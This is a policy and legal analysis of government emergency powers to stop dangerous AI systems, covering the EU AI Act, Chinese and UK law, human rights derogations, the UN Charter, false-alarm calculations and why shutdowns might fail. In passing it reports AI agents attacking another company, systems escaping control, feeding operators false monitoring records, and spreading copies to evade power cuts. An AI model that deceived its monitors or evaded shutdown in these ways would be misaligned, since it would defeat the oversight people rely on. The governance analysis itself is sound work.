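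Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can require measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk". The Act does not repeat this condition for withdrawing a model, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, it requires less evidence for withdrawal, the more drastic measure. A court would probably correct this by applying the EU's general principle of proportionality, but a drafter who borrows from Article 93 should apply the condition to both measures.

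Article 93 also has no fast procedure for emergencies. The AI Office would normally request documents, evaluate the model and perhaps hold talks with the developer before acting. This process is reasonable for a model with weak safeguards, but far too slow for an attack that takes place over a weekend.

#### Which incidents developers must report

The AI Office relies on developers to report serious incidents, but what counts as one is open to dispute. The Act defines a serious incident by its results: a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An AI system that escaped its test environment without causing any of these results would not meet the definition.

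The code of practice also covers serious cybersecurity breaches. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) summarises its deadlines: two days for critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and longer for other harms. A company does not admit wrongdoing by reporting an incident.

Lawyers could disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has signed the code, and a break-in at another company looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. If it was one, OpenAI would have had to report it by July 25, five days after tracing the attack to its agents and ten days before the deadline under the AI Kill Switch Act. But the AI Act exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market. OpenAI could have argued that the exemption applied because the incident involved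 its unreleased research model. The AI Office could have argued that OpenAI still had to report it because GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, was also involved.

The harm-based definition in the Act would leave regulators unaware of near misses, and the code covers only companies that choose to sign it.

### AI in China's emergency planning

China has gone further than the others in naming AI as a possible source of emergencies. In February 2025, its National Emergency Response Plan listed "artificial intelligence security" as an area for monitoring and prevention, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases. Two months later, President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

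The powers come from China's Emergency Response Law, so AI's inclusion in the plan does not trigger them. The law covers sudden events that cause or may cause serious harm to society and require an emergency response. It divides them into natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and public security incidents. AI has no category of its own, but accidents and public security incidents are broad enough categories to include many AI disasters. When an event falls under the law, local and national governments can stop dangerous business activities and close or restrict facilities, presumably including data centres. The Cybersecurity Law also lets the State Council, China's cabinet, authorise temporary limits on internet communications in a particular area.

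China's regulators can also act before an emergency. Companies must register public AI services that could influence opinion, and must pass a security assessment before releasing them. But according to Zhang and colleagues, these rules mostly address content and ordinary security rather than catastrophe. They also apply to services for the public, so they might not cover a dangerous model that a company used only internally.

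A national standards committee, TC260, published more specific but non-binding guidance in September 2025. It sorts AI security incidents into ten types and four levels of severity, and follows the Emergency Response Law's four phases: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. It recommends automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

Zhang and colleagues propose to strengthen the first two phases by having regulators require developers to test for catastrophic risks and maintain safety frameworks like those of the leading American companies. They compare these requirements to building codes that prevent fires, as opposed to fire escapes. Some Chinese organisations have already moved in this direction. A 2025 framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the company Concordia AI has "yellow lines" that call for more safeguards and "red lines" that can stop a model's development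 or release.

The proposal would fit China's existing system well, and tests before release would produce the evidence that an emergency official needs. But it relies on developers to choose sensible thresholds and test themselves honestly, which has been a weakness of the American policies too. It also adds little to the response phase, because Chinese officials already have very broad powers to stop a company and face far fewer checks from courts or legislators.

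### The powers compared

| Power | Trigger words | Who decides | What it allows | Main gap for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Emerging technology "essential to national security"; "unacceptable risk" of foreign military-intelligence use | Secretary of Commerce | A licence requirement for foreign access | Americans can keep using the model; remote access may not be an export |
| National Emergencies Act | "National emergency", undefined | President | Use of powers in other statutes | No power over AI of its own |
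| IEEPA | "Unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad | President, after declaring an emergency | Blocking transactions with a foreign interest | Fits badly if the danger begins in the US; exempts informational materials |
| Defense Production Act | "To promote the national defense" | President | Priority orders, allocation and information-gathering | Made for obtaining products, not stopping them |
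| Stafford Act | Need for federal help "to lessen or avert the threat of a catastrophe" | President, usually at a governor's request | Money, supplies and staff | No orders to AI companies |
| State continuity clauses | Usually a disaster from "enemy attack" | State legislature | Filling offices and changing procedures | A misaligned system may not be an enemy |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | Threat of "serious damage to human welfare", occurring or about to occur | Ministers, then Parliament within seven days | Almost any proportionate measure | No inspection beforehand; light penalties; UK only |
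| EU AI Act, Article 93 | "Necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model | No fast procedure; research models exempt |
| China's Emergency Response Law | Sudden event that causes or may cause serious harm to society | Local and national governments | Stopping business activities and closing facilities | No specific threshold for AI; few outside checks |

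## Applying international charters to a threat from AI

A government's emergency powers mostly apply only within its own borders, and treaties can limit how it uses them there. Human rights treaties let a state suspend some rights during an emergency that threatens "the life of the nation". The United Nations Charter lets the Security Council act against a "threat to the peace" anywhere in the world. Both phrases date from soon after the Second World War, and judges and diplomats have since interpreted them mostly in cases about war, terrorism and coups.

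### When a state may suspend rights

Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a UN treaty, set almost the same test. If an emergency threatens the life of the nation, a state may suspend (derogate from) some of its obligations, but only as far as the emergency strictly requires. It must still respect its other duties under international law. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023), some protections continue during the emergency, including the right to life and the bans on torture and slavery. A European state must also tell the Council of Europe what it is doing and why, and the ICCPR requires it to proclaim the emergency officially.

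A derogation excuses a government from a treaty obligation that it would otherwise break, but it gives the government no new power over an AI company, so officials still need a national law to act under. Many measures against an AI system would not require a derogation, because the European Convention already allows proportionate limits on property and free expression. An order to switch off a data centre for a week might well be lawful on that basis. A government would be more likely to need a derogation if it wanted to detain a laboratory's staff without trial, or keep people at home during a long blackout.

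The main tests come from two cases. In *Lawless v Ireland* (1961), about a man Ireland had detained without trial as a suspected IRA member, the Court required an exceptional crisis that affects the whole population and threatens the organised life of the community. In the *Greek Case* (1969), about the military government that had seized power in Greece in 1967, the European Commission of Human Rights added that the danger must be actual or imminent and that ordinary restrictions must be "plainly inadequate". The Commission, which at that time examined complaints before the Court did, found no such emergency in Greece.

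The table applies these tests to three situations.

| Test | Experts forecast an AI catastrophe within decades | A developer cannot find every copy of a model that could attack the power grid | AI-driven attacks have shut down hospitals and the power grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual or imminent | No | Arguably | Yes |
| Affects the whole nation | Only if the forecast comes true | Only if the model attacks | Yes, and a crisis in one region can be enough |
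| Threatens organised life | Only if the forecast comes true | Depends on what the copies can reach | Yes, if the failures last |
| Ordinary measures inadequate | No, because the legislature has time to pass a law | Only if existing powers cannot stop the copies | Probably |

The Court usually accepts a government's own judgment that an emergency exists, as it did over terrorism in Northern Ireland and the attempted coup in Turkey in 2016. But in 2021, it ruled that Armenia had not shown that protests after an election threatened the life of the nation.

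#### How close the danger must be

Imminence is the hardest test for a forecast danger to meet. The leading case is *A and Others v United Kingdom* (2009). After the September 11 attacks, the UK derogated from the Convention to hold foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without charge. The detainees argued that no attack on Britain was imminent. The Court disagreed, because an attack could have come at any time without warning, and a state need not "wait for disaster to strike". It judged the danger mainly on what the government had known in 2001, though it also noted the London bombings of July 2005.

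On this reading, a danger can be imminent if it could materialise at any moment, even if nobody can say it probably will. That would help a government facing what Apollo Research calls a state of vulnerability, in which a single malfunction could cause a disaster. But the British government had evidence that people were planning serious attacks, and showed some of that evidence to judges in secret. A survey of AI researchers is much weaker evidence. A closer equivalent would be records showing that a particular system could do great damage, had the access needed to do so and was already evading its operators.

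A company challenging an emergency measure could cite the Siracusa Principles, which 31 experts drew up in 1984 to explain the ICCPR's emergency clause. Under them, a state may not impose a measure "merely because of an apprehension of potential danger". The principles are not binding, but they suggest that a court might not extend the reasoning about terrorism to a danger with no history of attacks.

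One British judge, Lord Hoffmann, had taken a stricter view of how grave the threat must be. He thought that terrorism, however deadly, did not threaten "our institutions of government or our existence as a civil community". A takeover by a misaligned AI system would easily meet this standard. Because the gravity of the AI threat is obvious, the dispute is about whether it is real and close, rather than whether a plainly real danger is grave enough, as is usual with terrorism.

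Gradual disempowerment would probably not justify a derogation. The Court has never required an emergency to be short, and it accepted one in Northern Ireland that lasted many years. But a government that can see a problem developing over decades has time to use ordinary law.

#### Whether the measure fits the danger

The UK persuaded the Court that there was an emergency but still lost the case. It had held some foreign suspects for more than three years but had not detained British citizens who posed the same kind of threat. The Court found this discriminatory and disproportionate.

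The American export order of June 2026 had a similar weakness, because it cut foreigners off from models that Americans could still legally use. Losing access to an AI model is far less serious than losing liberty, and the United States has not joined the European Convention. But drafters can still learn from the British case that a measure should cover whoever or whatever poses the danger, even if foreigners are easier to restrict.

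Derogating can also protect rights. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, Greene (2020) argued that European states should use Article 15 for their lockdowns, because otherwise people might come to accept exceptional powers as normal. Greene considered the pandemic the closest thing to an "ideal state of emergency". The argument works well for an AI-driven cyberattack that spreads quickly and then ends, but less well for a danger that could last as long as the technology, because the derogation might never end either.

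### Threats to the peace under the UN Charter

Article 39 of the United Nations Charter makes the Security Council responsible for determining whether a threat to the peace exists. The Council must do this before it can adopt enforcement measures, as the United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace* explains. Chapter VII of the Charter then offers three kinds of response:

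- Article 40 lets the Council call for provisional measures to stop the situation from getting worse.
- Article 41 covers measures without armed force, such as cutting trade and communications.
- Article 42 allows military action if the Council considers the other measures inadequate.

Although Article 41 of the UN Charter dates from 1945, it suits AI well. It lets the Security Council interrupt "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication", which could include a data centre's internet connections. It also lets the Council cut trade, which could include the supply of chips. These measures can be binding because member states have agreed to carry out the Council's decisions.

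The legal threshold for the UN Security Council to find a threat to the peace is low. Wilson (2015), in *Collective Security, ‘Threats to the Peace’, and the Ebola Outbreak*, points out that Article 39 of the UN Charter does not require an armed attack, a military threat or even a dispute between states. The Council has found threats to the peace in human rights abuses, the removal of elected governments and international terrorism. Wilson describes the Council's decisions as essentially political and thinks only an extreme one would exceed its powers. The Council could therefore find that an escaped AI system threatens the peace without proving that anyone might die, let alone that humanity might not survive.

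Voting rules limit the Security Council's power under Chapter VII of the UN Charter much more than the need for evidence does. A decision needs the votes of nine of the Council's fifteen members, and China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto it. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so the Council could not act against them unless their own governments agreed, and a government that agreed could usually stop its own company without the Council's help. Chapter VII would be more useful for stopping a dangerous project in another country, or for making every country switch off copies of a system that had already spread.

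The Charter has one way around a veto, but only for milder measures. Under Chapter VI, the Council can investigate a dispute and recommend a settlement, and a country that is a party to the dispute must abstain. If AI agents escaped from an American laboratory and damaged Brazil's power grid, and the Council treated Brazil's complaint as a dispute, the United States could not veto an investigation. But the United States could argue that the incident was a "situation", which the abstention rule does not cover, and another permanent member could still veto the investigation.

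#### Ebola as a precedent

In September 2014, the Council determined that the "unprecedented extent" of the Ebola outbreak in Africa was a threat to international peace and security. It had never done so for a health issue before, according to The Global Observatory, and a record 134 countries co-sponsored the resolution. The Council's reason was that the outbreak was undermining the stability of the worst-affected countries and might lead to civil unrest, according to the full text in the United Nations' *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)* (2014). A resolution on AI could use the same reasoning if a system had disabled banks or hospitals in several countries.

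The Ebola resolution is good evidence that a threat to the peace need not be military, but it gives little reason to think the Council would order anyone to stop an AI system. The resolution does not cite Chapter VII. It "encourages", "calls on" and "urges" governments to act, including by lifting travel restrictions. The Council was also responding to a disaster already under way, with cases doubling every three weeks, and the presidents of Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea had asked the UN for help. By contrast, a government whose leading AI company was losing control of a model might prefer not to disclose it.

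Resolution 1540, from 2004, is a better precedent for a danger that has not yet appeared. The Security Council declared the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons a threat to the peace, without having to show that a particular attack was coming. Acting under Chapter VII, it required every state to pass laws to keep these weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. A similar resolution could require every state to license the largest AI training runs. But Resolution 1540 did not restrict the permanent members' nuclear arsenals, whereas a resolution on frontier AI would most restrict companies in two of those members, the United States and China.

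### Human survival in international law

International law has more often considered the survival of a state than the survival of humanity. In a 1996 opinion, the International Court of Justice could not decide whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons in an extreme case of self-defence in which "the very survival of a State would be at stake". The court therefore left open whether one state's survival could justify using weapons that endanger everyone else. The opinion gives little support to someone who wants to protect humanity from AI. A government could even cite it to justify building a dangerous AI system, by arguing that its survival depended on doing so before a rival did.

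UN documents rarely treat existential risk as a category. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson searched the UN's digital library and found that 67 of 97 mentions of existential risks were about nuclear war, according to *Recent publications July 2020*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Reinmar Nindler's 2019 article on the UN's capability to manage existential risks is one of the few to concentrate on AI. According to *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, the small literature on whether the UN and international law are fit for such risks relies on a rather cursory overview of institutions.

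The Security Council has discussed AI but has made no finding about it under Article 39. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records briefings in July 2023 and December 2024, neither of which involved a vote. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes another Council discussion in September 2025, when officials and company representatives called for more international scrutiny. The General Assembly has passed resolutions on AI, including one on military AI in December 2024 that 159 countries supported and only Russia and North Korea opposed. But the Assembly can only make recommendations on questions of peace and security.

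Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, gave the strongest recent warning in September 2026, when he said that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity" (Reuters, *AI could pose ‘existential’ risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns*, 2026). In the same speech, he asked the countries that develop AI or supply its makers to agree on red lines, or things the technology must never do (The Next Web, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also lists human survival among the things AI might threaten, and finds that international bodies do too little to restrain the sources of such risks. These statements may make a treaty more likely, but they do not trigger any legal power.

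*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states already have an international obligation to regulate AI, although existing rules cover issues such as privacy and consumer safety separately and do not treat AI as an existential threat. If that is right, a government could break international law by failing to regulate AI. But such a duty would be too general to determine which system an official should stop, or when.

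### Agreements prepared for a crisis

A new treaty could be more specific, but the countries that matter most have little reason to sign one. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that the United States sees no need for international limits when it can regulate its own industry, and that China cannot accept inspections that expose confidential model weights. They expect rapid progress only after a crisis has made inaction too damaging. For example, the Chernobyl disaster led to new nuclear safety rules, and the 2007–08 financial crisis led to stricter rules for banks.

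Chatham House therefore recommends writing "off-the-shelf" agreements now, which governments could adopt quickly in an emergency. Countries would agree in advance on the main obligations, the wording and how to check compliance. They would divide the text into parts so they could use only those that suited the crisis, and rely on existing institutions for enforcement as far as possible. The paper's example is an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The United States had a full draft ready years before governments agreed on the amendment in 2016.

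That example shows the value of having a draft ready, but not that a crisis would make governments sign it. Countries had years to negotiate the ozone amendment, but they might have only days to agree on a response to a rogue AI system. Wilkinson and colleagues admit that the use of any draft would depend on political will at the time. They also assume that people can recover from the first crisis, so their plan suits bounded loss of control much better than an existential catastrophe.

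A dormant agreement would also need a trigger. Chatham House suggests that crossing an agreed red line could activate procedures, such as reporting the use of AI to design biological weapons. But rivals will probably dispute the facts in a crisis, so the agreement should specify who decides whether someone has crossed the line. The paper calls for governments' AI safety institutes to become trusted technical authorities, and the agreement could give them this job. They could certify, for example, that a model was running outside its developer's control, and leave governments to decide how to respond.

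#### A treaty that needs no emergency

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a draft treaty that would ban the development of AI systems above an agreed amount of computing. The ban would always apply, so nobody would have to establish that a catastrophe was near. The draft takes some of its principles from the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons.

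A permanent cap is better than an emergency clause at preventing dangerous systems, because it applies before anyone builds them. But it would also stop some harmless projects and, like the computing thresholds in national laws, would need regular updates. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a possible model for an AI treaty, lets a country withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its "supreme interests". North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. A similar clause in an AI treaty could let a government leave just when it was close to building the system that the treaty was meant to prevent.

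### Promises made in late 2026

Governments made several promises about AI in the autumn of 2026, but none created a binding limit on frontier models. On November 9, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and promise to share warnings about serious incidents, but that the text contains no deadlines or common limits on risk.

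Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Countries are free to ignore the request.

The table separates the texts that create legal obligations from those that do not.

| Text | Is it binding? | What triggers action? | What follows? |
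|---|---|---|---|
| European Convention, Article 15, and ICCPR, Article 4 | Yes, for states that have joined | A public emergency that threatens the life of the nation | The state may suspend some rights, within limits |
| UN Charter, Chapter VII | Yes, for all UN members | The Security Council finds a threat to the peace | Recommendations, sanctions or force |
| Ebola resolution of 2014 | Its requests to governments were not orders | The extent of the outbreak | Calls for aid and open borders |
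| Chatham House's dormant agreements | Not until states adopt them | A crisis, or the crossing of an agreed red line | Whatever the parties have prepared |
| Compute cap treaty | No, it is only a draft | Computing above the cap | A ban on development |
| Paris Call | No | A serious incident, for the promise to share warnings | Warnings to the other signatories |
| Guterres's call | No | None | Negotiations, if countries agree to them |

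The United States and China have also begun to talk directly about AI. After a summit in September, the US government announced a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. When the two presidents met again in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US Treasury Secretary said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that neither government had put this in a written statement.

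The incident channel may be the most useful of these promises in an emergency, though it does not oblige either country to stop a model. Chatham House recommends such links and compares them to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. If an American AI system attacked Chinese computers without anyone's permission, a quick call could help persuade Beijing that the attack was not deliberate. But American officials could not warn China until the developer had traced the attack to its own system, which took OpenAI nine days in the Hugging Face case.

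## Guarding against false alarms, abuse and failed shutdowns

An official with emergency powers may use them when there is no danger, may use them to gain an advantage over a company or a political opponent, or may give a justified order that fails to stop the AI system. Delay gives other people time to check the evidence, which makes false alarms and abuse less likely, but it also gives a dangerous system time to spread.

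### False alarms

Real losses of control are probably much rarer than behaviour that looks like one, so even an accurate test could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that one in every 100 alarming signals about AI systems is real. An agency has a test that catches 90 per cent of the real cases but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. Out of 10,000 signals, the results would be:

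| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real danger | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No danger | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 flagged cases, 90 are real, or about 15 per cent. An official who knew only that the test caught 90 per cent of real cases might think a flagged system was almost certainly dangerous, even though the odds against its being dangerous would be more than five to one.

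A second test would reduce false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, about 77 per cent of the signals flagged by both would be real. But if the agency acted only on those signals, it would miss 19 of the 100 real cases instead of 10. The tests' mistakes might also be related, since a system that could hide its behaviour from one might hide it from the other.

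These figures are invented. To get real figures, a regulator would have to collect reports of false alarms as well as genuine ones.

#### When a shutdown is worth its cost

An official may be right to act on an alarm that is probably false. Suppose that a shutdown costs $5 billion and, if the danger is real, has a 50 per cent chance of averting a $1 trillion loss. The shutdown breaks even when the probability of real danger is

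p = cost / (chance of success × loss) = $5 billion / (0.5 × $1,000 billion) = 1%

A signal that the test flags has a 15 per cent chance of being real, which easily justifies the shutdown, but the chance for an unflagged signal is about one in a thousand, which is too low to justify it.

Cheaper measures break even at a lower probability that the alarm is real. If suspending some of a system's accounts for three days cost $50 million and had a 10 per cent chance of averting the same loss, it would break even at a probability of 0.05 per cent. An official could therefore start with a short restriction and use the time to find out whether the alarm was real.

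If the official shut down every flagged system, every 100 signals would lead to about five needless shutdowns, costing roughly $25 billion. An official who never has to compensate anyone has little reason to consider that cost. But automatic compensation would reward a company that caused the alarm by hiding a problem. A sensible rule would compensate a company if it had reported honestly and a later review found no serious danger. Repeated false alarms would also make people less likely to believe the next warning, an effect not included in the calculation.

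#### Why an unlimited loss would justify a permanent emergency

The larger the possible loss, the lower the probability needed to justify a shutdown. For a loss of $1,000 trillion, the break-even probability would be 1 in 100,000. If extinction counts as an unlimited loss, that probability falls towards zero, and an official could shut down any system that nobody could prove completely safe. Because no test can prove that, the emergency would never end.

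Even sceptical forecasts would not prevent this. A group of sceptical forecasters put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12 per cent, which is 120 times the break-even probability for a $1,000 trillion loss. Their estimate covered all AI systems over many decades, but an official determined to act could easily overlook that.

Opponents of a shutdown can claim an unlimited loss too. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) predicts that the switch itself will cause disaster. Someone could also argue that the halted system would have prevented a deadly pandemic. If both sides claim an unlimited loss, the calculation cannot show whether to shut the system down.

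A rule of evidence can prevent this. Before acting, the official should have to establish facts about a particular system to a fixed standard, such as reasonable grounds to believe that it is acting outside its operators' control and could do serious harm. The size of the possible harm should not lower that standard, though it can help determine how drastic the measure may be once the official has met it. Each renewal should require fresh evidence, because otherwise the official could keep renewing the measure by citing a danger that nobody can rule out.

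The rule would sometimes stop an official from switching off a system that was about to cause a catastrophe, because the evidence was too thin. The official could still inspect the system, since an inspection should require less proof than a shutdown. A legislature that thought the general risk was too high could restrict all such systems by ordinary law.

### How governments use emergency powers

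There is evidence that stronger emergency powers may not save lives. In *Emergencies*, the economists Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) examined natural disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. They scored each country's constitution on how easily the government could declare an emergency and on which powers it gained by doing so, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, taking property or censoring the press. After allowing for the number of people a disaster affected, they found that more people died where the constitution gave the executive more power. Basic rights also suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency.

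Bjørnskov and Voigt had not expected the result on deaths. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext for gaining power. After a hurricane struck the Dominican Republic in the early 1930s, Rafael Trujillo declared martial law, imposed "emergency taxes" and used the disaster to strengthen a dictatorship that lasted until 1961. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Mauritius, Thailand and Serbia suspended their legislatures, and Bangladesh and Nigeria suspended court operations.

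The study shows a correlation, which could arise because countries with sweeping emergency powers may also have weaker hospitals or rescue services. Earlier research on emergency clauses and human rights has produced contradictory results. A government can also rescue people from a flood without special powers, but it may have no other legal way to stop a private company's AI system. The findings are therefore a weak argument against having any emergency power over AI, but a good reason not to assume that a broader power would make people safer.

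Governments also break their existing emergency rules. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) identified 115 of 853 emergency declarations as unlawful. Unlawful declarations were more likely after political turmoil than after natural disasters. Among 97 emergencies that followed domestic events, they were also more likely where the constitution listed more grounds for declaring an emergency. That last finding supports keeping the list of grounds short, but *Contracting for Catastrophe* finds that constitutions have been adding grounds.

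Stricter rules on declaring an emergency may not help when they matter most. *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) found that governments declare more emergencies over natural disasters when doing so is easy, but that this does not hold for political turmoil. An AI emergency could resemble either, because it might begin with an accident, but people would probably dispute the facts, as they do in a political crisis. Drafters should therefore pay as much attention to the rules for ending an emergency as to the rules for declaring one.

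#### Making an emergency end

An expiry date is not enough if renewal is easy. Israel has been under a state of emergency since 1948, although its parliament votes every year on whether to renew it. Temple University's *Permanent Emergency* argues that the votes have become routine. It describes an "exit problem" in which constitutions specify who can declare an emergency, and how, but do too little to make sure it ends.

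The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, proposed that a US national emergency lapse within about 20 days unless Congress approves it, and that each yearly renewal require approval from Congress as well as the president.

The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a stricter system in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), which he wrote in response to the September 11 attacks. The executive could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency for two or three months. Extending it for another two months would require 60 per cent of the votes, the two months after that 70 per cent, and any further extension 80 per cent. At that last stage, 21 members of a 100-member chamber could end the emergency by refusing to extend it. Ackerman would also give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency.

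Rising majorities would work well for a faulty system that engineers could repair or remove within months, but less well for a lasting danger, because a small minority could lift the order while the system was still unsafe. By then, however, the legislature would have had time to restrict such systems through an ordinary law, which would need only a simple majority.

#### Control over AI as a source of power

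An emergency power over AI could help a government gain power in other areas. An official who decides which systems may run could favour obedient companies or reserve the best systems for the government. A lecture for LawAI, a legal research institute, lists the expansion of emergency powers first among five ways AI could concentrate authority in the White House.

Better technology for stopping AI could increase this danger. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a 2024 think-tank proposal for AI chips that would run only with valid authorisation. The chips could stop a dangerous system very quickly, but whoever issued the authorisations could also shut down the systems of a political opponent or competitor.

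Officials can also pressure a company by threatening to use such a power. When the Pentagon threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a critic quoted in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* summed up the message to American business as "do business on our terms, or we will end your business".

Days before the June 2026 export order against Anthropic, Dario Amodei argued that the government should be able to stop dangerous models, but with guardrails against arbitrary use. Small Wars Journal (2026) calls the order the kind of abuse he warned about. That may be too strong, since the government may have had good reasons it did not publish. But without outside review, nobody can tell a mistaken order from a punitive one. An independent technical body should therefore check the facts, and no official whose department is in a dispute with the company should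 decide alone.

### Whether to pass a flawed law quickly

Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier objected in October 2026 that proposals for AI kill switches leave unclear when using one is justified, who decides, and what gets shut off. The AI Kill Switch Act names the person who decides but is much vaguer on the other two points.

The case for acting anyway is that a legislature cannot write a good law in the middle of an attack. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, says that OpenAI's models "roamed the internet unchecked for four days" during the Hugging Face incident. Lieu said in November that Congress could pass his bill before its term ends in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026).

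Congress needs to act before the next incident, but it does not have to pass this bill. On November 18, Lieu's colleagues elected him to the fourth-highest post among House Democrats. He will help set the chamber's agenda when his party takes control in January, so he could soon introduce a corrected bill. If Congress does not want to wait, it could pass a narrower law now that lets officials order inspections, the preservation of records and pauses of a few days, and that expires after a year. Officials could then act in an emergency, and the current bill's faults would not become permanent.

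### Why a shutdown might fail

Even a lawful and well-judged order is useless if nobody can carry it out. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), examines whether US authorities could stop a runaway AI system by cutting its electricity. It treats cutting the power as the last of six increasingly disruptive steps.

| Step | Who would act | Why it might fail |
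|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | The developer or the company running the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect the system and cancel its passwords | The developer or cloud provider | The system has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on other people's computers |
| 4. Shut down the data centre | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses, does not respond or has lost control of its own computers |
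| 5. Cut the data centre's network connections | Several internet and property companies | One connection stays open, or the legal authority is unclear |
| 6. Cut the electricity | The power company, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the system moves abroad |

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly. If the companies involved would not act voluntarily, the most realistic option would be a court order, which takes time. They argue that most proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would do it.

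In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial hacking and runs it on rented space in a data centre. Over several weeks, the system breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and power companies, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It also gives the firm false records, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The developer of the original model cannot control the adapted system or switch it off.

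The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not solve this. A mid-sized firm is unlikely to earn $500 million a year from one AI system, so the Secretary could not give the firm an order. The developer might earn enough to receive an order, but would be unable to obey it.

Cutting the electricity could also fail for physical reasons. In two recent events, data centres kept running on backup power after losing grid power. Running a model takes much less computing than training one, so a system could operate from many smaller sites that are harder to find. If it could move to new computers faster than officials could locate it, cutting the power would probably achieve nothing.

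The paper is mainly about moderately dangerous systems. If a system threatened civilisation, officials might disregard the legal obstacles, but they would also be ignoring the law's limits on their actions. This is a good reason to create in advance a lawful way for them to act, even if they might still act outside the law in a real emergency.

#### The harm of switching off

A successful shutdown could do more damage than the system it stopped. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that US energy, transport and communications networks are coming to depend on AI. A fault in a bank's model might cause a needless fraud alert, but a fault in a power or water company's control system could leave homes without electricity or water, and so could a government order to switch that system off. As AI replaces workers, fewer people will also be able to take over when a system stops.

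If hospitals and power companies came to rely on the system, and this raised the cost of a shutdown from $5 billion to $100 billion, the break-even probability would rise from 1 to 20 per cent. The flagged signal, with its 15 per cent chance of being real, would no longer justify an order. A society could therefore lose the practical ability to switch off its AI systems without any change to its emergency law.

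*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* argues that backup arrangements will make leaders more willing to order a shutdown, because they will know that people can cope with it. It gives priority to supplies of food, medicine and power. Its most drastic response to a system that is deliberately resisting human control would shut down power and production, accepting catastrophic harm to prevent existential harm. Losing electricity could endanger people on life support, so this measure should require much stronger evidence than any other.

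Officials can often avoid such harm by stopping only part of a system. Axios describes a commercial product that can halt a single request, a session, one AI agent or a company's entire account. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, suggest four questions for an official to answer before giving an order:

- Where is the incident coming from?
- What is the least disruptive way to stop it?
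- Who controls the means of doing so, and how can officials contact them?
- How will officials check that it worked?

An official also needs to know when to let the system run again. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* warns that dormant copies could restart if people restored service before removing the threat. The system therefore should not come back on automatically when a shutdown order expires. If the order expires while engineers are still looking for copies, the law should require the operator to show that a restart is safe.

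#### Preparing before a crisis

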